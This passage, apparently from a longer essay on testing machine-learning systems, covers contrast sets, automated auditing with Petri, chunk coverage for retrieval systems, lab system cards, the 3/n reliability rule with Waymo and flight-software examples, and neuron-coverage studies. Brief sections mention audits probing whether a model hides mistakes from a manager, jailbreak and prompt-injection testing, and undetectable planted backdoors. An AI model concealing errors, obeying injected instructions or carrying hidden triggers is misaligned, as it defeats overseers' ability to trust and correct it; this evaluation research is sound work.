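The model that always answers "neutral" does badly once a tester edits the text enough to change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the experts who build a test set should edit its examples this way. One film review called the premise "promising" but said the film failed to connect with its audience. They changed a few phrases so that the premise was "perfect" and the film did connect, which changed the label from negative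 to positive but kept most of the wording. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every member right.

The edits are meant to expose shortcuts that raise a model's score on an ordinary test set. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can learn to rule out that relationship whenever it sees the word "cat". It will score well because the test set has the same gap as the training data, much as ALVINN steered well wherever there was grass.

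Gardner and colleagues edited examples from ten test sets, and in all ten the model they tried did worse on the edited versions. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the model got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To find out whether the edited texts were simply harder, members of the team who had not written the edits took four of the tests. Their accuracy on film reviews fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 93.9%. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a test about which person or thing a phrase refers to, where the model lost 15.1 points.

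A program that analyses sentence structure was tested on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". It got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs. Since there were two plausible choices each time, this means the program mostly went by the words before "with" and ignored what came after.

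Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took between 17 and 50 hours. In 2020 there was little alternative because, as Gardner and colleagues pointed out, a program that could reliably edit an input so that its correct answer changed would usually have to be able to do the task already. Current language models can do many of these tasks, so it is now practical to have them do much of the test writing.

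### Tests that models write

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model, the auditor, to test another. A developer writes a short "seed" instruction, such as "find out whether the model hides its mistakes from a manager". The auditor invents a scenario to fit, writes the user's messages and chooses what to try next based on the replies. It can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 seeds, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of ways to make such scenarios look more like real use.

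The auditor can produce any number of conversations from one seed, but someone still has to come up with the seed. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested whether Petri would find the odd, hidden preferences of some models. Petri's built-in 111 seeds and 38 scoring categories concerned misaligned behaviour, so nothing prompted the auditor to look for a harmless-seeming bias, and the judge had no category for one. Because the researchers knew what they were looking for, they could write five seeds of their own and instruct the auditor to ask short, separate questions, since a long scenario tended to obscure the preference.

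*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) automates more of the testing, using models to devise whole families of tasks and then to write a report on the surprising successes and failures. This may turn up tasks that no developer would have listed, but the range of the tests depends on what a model selects as worth testing. A blind spot shared by the tester and the tested model would probably stay hidden.

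### Coverage of a document store

One type of language system comes with a ready-made list for testers to work from, the passages of text it can look up. Many organisations connect a language model to their own documents, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into passages called chunks and converts each into a sequence of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software finds the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's and puts them in the model's prompt. If the right chunk is not among them, the model has to answer without it.

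Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, measure how much of the store a set of test questions reaches:

$$\text{chunk coverage} = \frac{\text{chunks retrieved at least once}}{\text{all chunks in the store}}$$

If the store has 100 chunks and every test question retrieves the same three, the tests cover 3% of the chunks, even if all the answers are correct. The tester can then pick questions that retrieve chunks no test has reached, or have a language model write a question for each of those chunks.

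On five collections of medical and financial documents, random selection needed on average 1.7 times as many questions as this method to reach half of the attainable coverage. The attainable coverage was low, between 13% and 38%. In one financial collection, running all 3,454 ready-made questions left 87% of the 13,444 chunks untouched. Some of those chunks may be boilerplate that no user will ever need, so Kim and colleagues do not recommend aiming for 100%.

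They also measured how early in a series of tests the distinct faults appeared. On the four financial collections, choosing questions by coverage improved this measure by 10% to 25% over random order. On the medical one, the results ranged from slightly worse to 22% better, depending on the type of failure. Part of the gain follows from the definitions, because the researchers counted two failures as the same fault if the questions had retrieved nearly the same chunks, and their method favours questions that retrieve different ones. Chunk coverage also counts chunks retrieved for the wrong question, so a tester can use it to find documents the tests have missed, but not to judge whether the system handles the others well.

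### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the largest models describe their tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations representative of difficult ones from real use. OpenAI deliberately chose cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates therefore do not represent average use. The card also describes separate tests for pictures combined with text, for actions in connected apps, and for users under 18, in six categories that include eating disorders and emotional reliance.

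Several tests use long conversations, including some in which signs that a user may be planning violence or self-harm appear only when the messages are read together. OpenAI also reported tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in extended conversations with simulated users about mental health and emotional reliance. Anthropic tests single requests and longer conversations separately, and the results can differ. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but in longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 in coding, computer use and web browsing for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads.

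Anthropic's broadest test works much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. That is about two sessions per scenario, so the audit covers many scenarios with little repetition.

Such lists are usually criticised because a model may have learned to handle the listed cases and little else. To address this for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give forbidden help, OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts and took half of those in each test from an attacker not used in training. GPT-6 Astra refused most of them, which is fair evidence that it had learned more than one attacker's patterns. Its lead over earlier models is harder to interpret, because the attackers had built their prompts to defeat those models, and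 OpenAI says it expected the older models to score lower.

Six days after publication, OpenAI added to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That section covers whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 real tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Nobody had to imagine these situations in advance, but they all came from people working at an AI company, who are unlikely to use the tool as a first-time programmer or a worried teenager would.

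## What a finite number of passed tests proves

A tester who draws inputs at random from real use can calculate a limit on how often the system fails, including on inputs that nobody thought to list. No list of cases provides such a limit. The calculation is short, and much of the theory of testing deals with how far anyone can rely on the result.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the post office draws 1,000 digits at random from its daily mail and the network reads every one correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a network that fails rarely will often get through 1,000 images by luck. If it fails on a share $p$ of the mail, it passes one random test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out any $p$ so large that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

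$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a review of research on random testing, gives the exact form. The approximation is very close once $n$ reaches about 100. For the post office, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/$n$, and with two, to about 6.3/$n$.

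A tester who applies this method to many systems will state a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular network's failure rate is below 0.3% also depends on how good such networks usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The network that misreads crossed sevens, which make up one digit in a thousand, still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. To bring the limit on the error rate down to one in a thousand, the post office needs 3,000 tests without a failure. For one in a million it needs 3 million, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) compares the procedure to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an input and the mix of inputs matches real use. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works, so it is as valid for a neural network as for a tax program or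 a human clerk.

### Miles without a death

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe. If each mile counts as one test, they would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

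That is the best case. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies based their estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for these figures, because Kalra and Paddock used the exact formula to get the 275 million miles, and the bell curve is a good approximation for 96 deaths.

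How long the driving takes depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor asked why RAND assumed only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven nearly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* puts the fleet's current pace at more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months and 8.8 billion about 42 years. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a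 single death raises it to about 435 million. Waymo also collected most of this evidence with paying passengers on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before selling rides.

Plenty of data already exists for more frequent events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and about three actual ones, far too large a gap to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200.

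In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven fewer miles, 5.4 million. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. The cars had none, as ArenaEV notes, but a fleet as dangerous as the typical driver would also have had none with a probability of about 30% ($e^{-1.2}$). By the 3/n rule, the clean record shows only that the rate of such crashes was below two and a half times the human one. There was a clear reduction in airbag deployments and in injury crashes of all kinds over the same miles, because human drivers have many more of those than of crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

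### Flight software

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates than carmakers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli (1993), considers software that may fail with a probability of only $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails.

| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
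|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Even the time in the last row is too short, since the 3/n rule requires a run without failures three times as long as the average wait for a failure. Sifakis gives a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour for safety-critical machinery, which is a little easier to test, but one machine would still need to run for about 34,000 years without a failure.

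Developers normally fix the faults they find, but extrapolating from the improvement suggests that reaching the required reliability can still take impractically long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the other five programs.

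Testing takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs in use and answers quickly. If a program gets one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. Flight control is not such a system, because it processes ten or more inputs a second.

Some programs are small enough for a tester to try every input. Software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore, of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, estimated that a modest 32-core computer could try them all within a day. The digit network has more than $10^{1888}$ possible inputs.

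Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, point out that even a very low failure rate may not be low enough for a whole fleet. Suppose 400 airliners make 300 flights a year for 30 years, which is 3.6 million flights. If the software fails on average once in ten million flights, the fleet has only a 70% chance of never having a failure. For a million cars making 300 trips a year for ten years, the chance of no failures is only 5%, even if the software fails on average once in a billion trips.

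Their alternative is to estimate the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is 95%, the chance of a clean record is at least 95%, however many flights there are. They consider such a claim plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or where a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. A trained network with known errors on its test set isn't free of faults. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a proof of specific properties, like the one for the Stanford researchers' collision-avoidance network, which used the network's weights.

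Short tests are still useful for such systems. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a fault that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have revealed it.

### What the 3/n rule assumes

The calculation assumes that test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in use. If the mixes differ, but no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is below $3k/n$. Crossed sevens made up 0.1% of the digits in one region and 5% in the other, so $k$ is 50, and 1,000 tests without a failure in the first region only guarantee a failure rate below 15% in the second. If crossed sevens could never have appeared in the test, no such $k$ exists and the test provides no guarantee about them.

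This affects Waymo's record too. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The 271 million miles are good evidence about those roads but poor evidence about a rural road in Montana.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the maker of a pedestrian detector tests it on 10,000 video frames from 20 drives. Frames from one drive show the same weather, the same dirty lens and often the same pedestrian, so they tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case the maker has only 20 independent tests, and the limit is 14% instead of 0.03%.

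Errors in the oracle have a similar effect. If whoever checks the answers notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n. Ashmore adds that the test hardware must behave like the hardware in use, and that testing against written requirements cannot show that the requirements are wrong.

Finally, the rule applies to one fixed system. A developer who fixes every failure and reruns the same 1,000 inputs will eventually pass them all, but the new version has not been tested on a fresh random sample. Large fleets have the same problem because they accumulate miles over years of software updates. Miles driven by an old version count towards the new one only if there is some other reason to think the update made nothing worse.

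### Grouping inputs or drawing them at random

Many testers find random testing wasteful because it keeps testing ordinary cases. Chen and colleagues recount that Myers, whose textbook popularised equivalence groups, thought random testing was probably the poorest method, while another book from the 1970s recommended it for the final test of a program. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods in simulations and found, to almost everyone's surprise, that testing one input from each equivalence group was only slightly better at finding failures than testing the same number of random inputs.

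Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that the simulation had been biased against grouping, so they varied the number of groups, the share of groups with many failures and how uniform each group was. In every variation, random testing was at least 80% as effective as grouped testing. In the original case, 32 random tests were as good as 25 tests from 25 groups.

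Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with mathematics. If a share $\theta$ of all inputs fails, $n$ random tests find at least one failure with probability

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n$$

If the tester instead takes $n_i$ inputs from group $i$, whose failure rate is $\theta_i$, the probability is

$$P_{\text{groups}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

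Which is larger depends on where the failures are. Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, and its pedestrian detector fails on 50 of the 1,000. The carmaker can afford to label ten images. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

| The 50 failures | Ten at random | Five day, five night | Nine day, one night |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at night | 40.1% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
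| All by day | 40.1% | 24.9% | 40.2% |
| 45 by day, 5 at night | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Splitting the tests equally works very well if the detector fails at night, because the tester checks five night images and half of all night images are failures. If all the failures are in daylight, the same split uses half the tests on night images, which contain no failures. If the detector fails at the same rate in both groups, grouping makes no difference.

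In the last column, the tester divides the tests among the groups in proportion to their size. This does at least as well as random choice in every row. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that it always does, and that no other way of dividing the tests has the same guarantee for every program. Weyuker and Jeng had already shown that it does at least as well when the groups are of equal size. The gain is usually modest. In experiments on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, a version of this method with one test in each of many equal-sized groups was on average about 7.5% better than random testing, and at most 27% better.

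Hamlet and Taylor concluded that grouping test inputs helps when it directs extra tests to places where failures are likely, and that making each group uniform matters much less than people had assumed. They suggested "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that was written by the least experienced programmer, has failed before, or makes somebody uneasy. For a neural network, a tester might similarly pick conditions that were rare in the training data.

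The effort per test also matters. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic method that takes exactly one input from each group of inputs that all fail or all pass, and examines how much analysis the method can do per test before random testing becomes more efficient. With images, much of the effort goes into labelling, which both methods require. Sorting images into day and night is easy by comparison, though sorting them by something like "confusing shadows" may not be.

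When every test passes, however, random testing has the advantage. If ten random images all pass, the exact version of the 3/n rule limits the detector's failure rate to 26%. If the tester takes five images from each group and all pass, the limit is 41%, because the five daytime images are the only evidence about 90% of the inputs. According to Hamlet and Taylor, one passed test in each of 100 groups shows with high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, however well the tester chose the groups. So a developer who uses groups to find faults should draw a separate random sample to estimate how often the finished system fails.

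### Two models that differ only on rare inputs

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava worked out how badly random tests can mislead when the mix of inputs changes after testing. In one of his examples, developers test a car on a dataset with hardly any snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

Suppose two driving networks give identical answers except in snow, where the safe one drives normally and the unsafe one does not. Snowy inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution and a share $\delta$ of real use. Srivastava scores each answer with a loss from 0 (perfect) to 1. On snowy inputs, the unsafe network's average loss is higher than the safe network's by $L$. The tester knows all this but not which network is in the car, and has to estimate that network's average loss in real use.

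Suppose that $\varepsilon$ = 1/100,000, $\delta$ = 0.3 and $L$ = 0.5, and that the safe network has zero loss. The argument then has four steps.

1. A single random test can distinguish the networks only if the input is snowy, which has a probability of $\varepsilon$.
2. The chance that $m$ tests contain no snow is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 10,000 tests it is about 90%.
3. The average losses in use differ by $\delta L$, which is 0.15 here.
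4. Without snow in the test, the record is the same for both networks, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe network and wrong by 0.15 for the unsafe one. An estimate of 0.075 is wrong by 0.075 for each.

Srivastava's theorem states that, for at least one of the two networks, the expected error is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

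With these numbers it is at least 0.034. The estimate of 0.075 in the last step suggests a bound twice as high, and a more direct proof does give $\delta L/2$ instead of $\delta L/4$. Srivastava's proof gives the smaller bound because it counts an error only when the estimate is closer to the wrong network's loss, and then counts that error as only half the gap.

More tests help very little until their number approaches $1/\varepsilon$.

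| Random tests | Chance of at least one snowy input | Error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.014 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.002 |

The last row is the 3/n rule in reverse, because it takes about $3/\varepsilon$ tests to see something that occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. The two results are consistent. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule limits both networks' failure rates on the test distribution to 0.03%. But snow is 30,000 times as common in use as in testing, so the limit for use, $3k/n$, is 900%, which rules out no failure rate.

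Real testers know less than Srivastava's tester, who knows the two possible networks and so can tell them apart from one bad answer in snow. A real tester who sees a single failure in 300,000 tests, and doesn't know that the car will be sold in a snowy region, may well report a failure rate of one in 300,000 and investigate no further.

In other respects, the theorem makes the situation look worse than it usually is. Srivastava says that he constructed the worst case and that the bounds don't imply that typical trained networks behave this way. A network that drives badly in heavy snow will probably also drive a little worse in sleet or on wet roads, which would give a tester some warning. The theorem also covers only testers who draw inputs at random from the test distribution. A tester who thinks of snow can collect 30 snowy images, and in this example the first one would reveal the difference.

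### Choosing questions one at a time

A tester can also choose each question in the light of earlier answers. After one odd result in sleet, the obvious thing to try next is snow. To find out whether this always helps, Srivastava constructs a network whose bad inputs have no pattern. A mathematical function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the network misbehaves whenever the number is below $\varepsilon$. Earlier answers then contain no clue about where the next bad input is. However cleverly the tester proceeds, the chance of hitting one in $m$ questions is at most $m\varepsilon$, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

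$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers as before, that is about one in a million. The bound is much smaller because it contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$. If the bad inputs are scattered without pattern, they are on average as rare in use as in testing, so there is little harm for the tester to miss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a patient, adaptive tester could overlook a fault that affects 30% of real use.

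A fault that often causes errors in use can escape testing only if the inputs that trigger it follow no pattern the tester can discover, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Accidental faults tend to affect inputs that resemble each other, such as crossed sevens or roads without grass. This resemblance let Pomerleau find the cause of his network's swerve by trying one picture after another. However, cryptographic proofs show that, under standard assumptions, someone with a secret key can plant a behaviour that no feasible number of test inputs will reveal.

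### What the white-box tester is allowed to see

Srivastava also proves a more encouraging result for white-box testers. Such a tester has a probe, a program that reads the network's internals and guesses whether the current input is one that sets off the bad behaviour. Its quality $\gamma$ is the share of bad inputs it recognises plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes over, minus one, so a probe that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within $r$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of being further off, it is enough to have

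$$m \;\ge\; \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from use and the same number from the test distribution. Since $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the formula, inspection seems to remove the problem of rare inputs.

But Srivastava's definitions let only the white-box tester draw samples from real use, which makes a great difference. In the snow example, nine random inputs from use would have a 96% chance of including at least one snowy one. A black-box tester who had such inputs, and could tell good answers from bad, could average the losses. By the same inequality that Srivastava's proof uses, about 740 inputs are enough to get within 0.05 of the true average loss with 95% confidence. For a probe with a quality of 0.8, his formula gives about 62,000.

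The probe's one real advantage is that it can estimate how common the bad inputs are in use without labels for the inputs from use. The tester still needs labelled test inputs to measure the loss on the bad ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/100,000, however, 62,000 test inputs would on average contain less than one snowy input. The proof does not account for this, because it treats the average loss on the inputs the probe flags as if it came from the whole sample. The tester also has to know how accurate the probe is, which is hard to establish without examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

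Samples from real use would therefore help either kind of tester, if the tester can get them before launch. A carmaker can do this by fitting cameras to ordinary cars in the places where it plans to sell. This is harder for the developer of a new chatbot, because people will think of many of their questions only after they start using it.

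## Experiments on whether covering more inputs finds more faults

Many testers who cannot sample real use choose test inputs to raise a coverage score instead. Suppose two teams each pick 200 digits to test the post office's network, and one team's set has the higher score. It would be useful to know whether that set also exposes more faults.

The two test sets have to be the same size for the comparison to mean much. A set of 2,000 digit images will nearly always have higher coverage and expose more faults than a set of 200, but both differences can be predicted from size alone.

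Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, made the comparison on six trained image classifiers. For each classifier, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images), which made 30 combinations of classifier and size. They scored every set with nine measures and counted the faults it exposed. For each combination, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the fault counts. This correlation is 100% if ranking the 60 sets by score gives the same order as ranking them by faults exposed, and close to zero if the two orders are unrelated.

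### Counting faults

If a test set contains 20 crossed 7s and the network misreads them all, the tester has found 20 wrong answers but only one fault. Three wrong answers, on a crossed 7, a faint 4 and a slanted 9, probably expose three faults and would be more useful to the developers. In ordinary software, a programmer can count faults by tracing failures to faulty lines of code. A network has no such lines, so researchers have to estimate the number of faults from the failures.

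Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults by grouping similar mistakes. They collected all the training and test images that a network got wrong and fed them to VGG-16, a separate network trained on a very large collection of labelled images. VGG-16 turned each image into 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. They added two more numbers, for the correct label and the wrong answer, compressed the result and used a program to find dense clusters. Each cluster counted as one fault, and a test set exposed that fault if it contained at least one image from the cluster.

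| Images | Network | Accuracy | Wrong test images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 87.9% | 1,215 | 85 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 12-layer network | 82.9% | 1,707 | 187 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
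| House numbers (SVHN) | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

To check that the clusters were real, the researchers took the ten largest for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. Average accuracy on these images, which had been zero by definition, rose to 67% for one network and 69% for the other. It rose to only 28% and 30% on images from the other clusters.

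So the images in a cluster share something a network can learn, but it may be little more than the label. A network trained on many cats it had misclassified as dogs may do better on the remaining ones simply because it is now more likely to output "cat". The researchers did not run this check on the smaller clusters, which are the great majority.

The method also leaves out mistakes that resemble no others, which made up between 3% and 9% of the test images the network got wrong. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because they think it matters more to find faults that cause frequent errors. Someone testing a pedestrian detector might disagree, because a single unusual failure can kill someone.

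### Neuron coverage

The first coverage score designed for neural networks was neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. It is a white-box measure, modelled on counting the lines of code that a test has run, but it counts units instead of lines. A unit counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

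$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{units activated by at least one test input}}{\text{all units}}$$

If 50 digits together activate 27 of the 30 hidden units in the post office's network, they cover 90% of those units. A few varied images are often enough to reach nearly 100%, so researchers devised finer measures. Some use the range of outputs each unit produced on the training data. Surprise coverage compares the whole pattern of activity for each test input with the patterns from training. The tester divides the scale from familiar to surprising into intervals and counts how many the test set reaches.

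The right-hand column of the table shows the number of set-ups, out of 30, in which Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a statistically significant positive correlation with faults.

| Measure | What it counts | Set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | units activated above a threshold | 2 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | sections reached when each unit's training range is cut into 1,000 | 5 |
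| Neuron boundary coverage | units pushed above or below their training range | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | units pushed above their training range | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | units that are ever among the three most active in their layer | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | intervals of how improbable the activity is, given the training data | 3 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | intervals of how far the activity is from that of training images | 0 |

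That makes 18 of 210 correlations. If none of the measures were related to faults, about five would have passed the significance test by chance. The measures may therefore give a little information about faults, but none worked consistently across networks and sizes.

One likely reason is that most of these measures treat each unit separately. Suppose a crossed seven activates some of the units that respond to ordinary sevens and some that respond to fours. If the test set already contains sevens and fours, all those units are covered. Adding the crossed seven then leaves neuron coverage unchanged, even though the network gets it wrong.

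Other researchers had reached similar conclusions since 2019, when Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between several such measures and the number of wrong answers on natural (unaltered) images. Most of the papers proposing the measures had tested them on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead the network. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues summarise Li's explanation, adversarial examples are found throughout the space that the measures divide, while natural errors are sparse, so covering more of the space finds many adversarial examples but few natural errors.

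In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), which also takes account of how units vary together. For a layer with $m$ units it is

$$\text{NLC}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{cov}(i,j)\right|$$

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. The covariance of two units, $\text{cov}(i,j)$, is large if their outputs rise and fall together, and the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output ranges.

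Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, doubt that this variance-based measure counts as coverage, because adding tests can lower it. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a unit, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the first two.

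To fix this, Yuan and colleagues counted only the inputs that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs that produce ±5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If the other two come first, only they count and the score is 100. Kim and colleagues put the standard test images in 20 random orders and recalculated the score each time. For the large ImageNet collection, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest for the same images and the same network. They also found that more than 89% of the score came from the last layer, so it measures little of what happens in the other layers.

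Kim and colleagues also question the assumption that a test set that exposes more faults should have higher coverage. A set made up entirely of adversarial examples could make the network fail every time while covering hardly any ordinary situations. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that slightly altered images are a weaker test than the originals if the alterations don't change the network's answers. To check this, Kim and colleagues generated 101 mutants, versions of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberate mistakes, and counted how many each set of images detected. The original images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it contradicts the assumed ranking.

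Nearly all this work concerns images, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage measures, including neuron coverage and NLC, on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They added various kinds of noise to texts and compared the altered texts that made a model give a wrong answer with those that did not. If coverage were a good guide to errors, the error-causing texts should raise it clearly more than the harmless ones, but the difference was only 0.32%. They conclude that both kinds of text raise coverage mostly because they are new.

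The measures did better as indicators of variety. Coverage changed as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the researchers varied how widely the texts were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they varied how evenly the texts were divided among categories. Using unit-by-unit coverage to guide the generation of new test texts increased the number of adversarial texts by less than 5%.

The models in this study date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest version of LLaMA tested has about 7 billion weights, so the result may not carry over exactly to current systems. The computation required is likely to be a bigger obstacle for those systems. Ren and colleagues already had to leave out a measure that applies t-way coverage to the units, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

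### Input Distribution Coverage

Counting combinations of input properties is more practical than counting combinations of units. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) describes a black-box method that, like CIT4DNN, learns these properties from the training data.

The simplest example uses dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The images have 4,096 pixels each but vary in only five ways: shape (3 kinds), size (6), rotation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). That makes 737,280 combinations, far fewer than the $2^{4096}$ possible patterns of black and white pixels.

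Suppose a tester has four images, one of which is completely black. The method has four steps.

1. **Filter out unrealistic inputs.** A program measures how well a model of the training data accounts for each image, then briefly trains the model further on that one image. If the fit improves a lot, the image is unlike the training data, and the program discards it. Here it discards the black image and keeps the other three.
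2. **Compress the rest.** A variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, turns each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. In the example there are ten numbers, but five hardly change from one image to the next, so the method ignores them.
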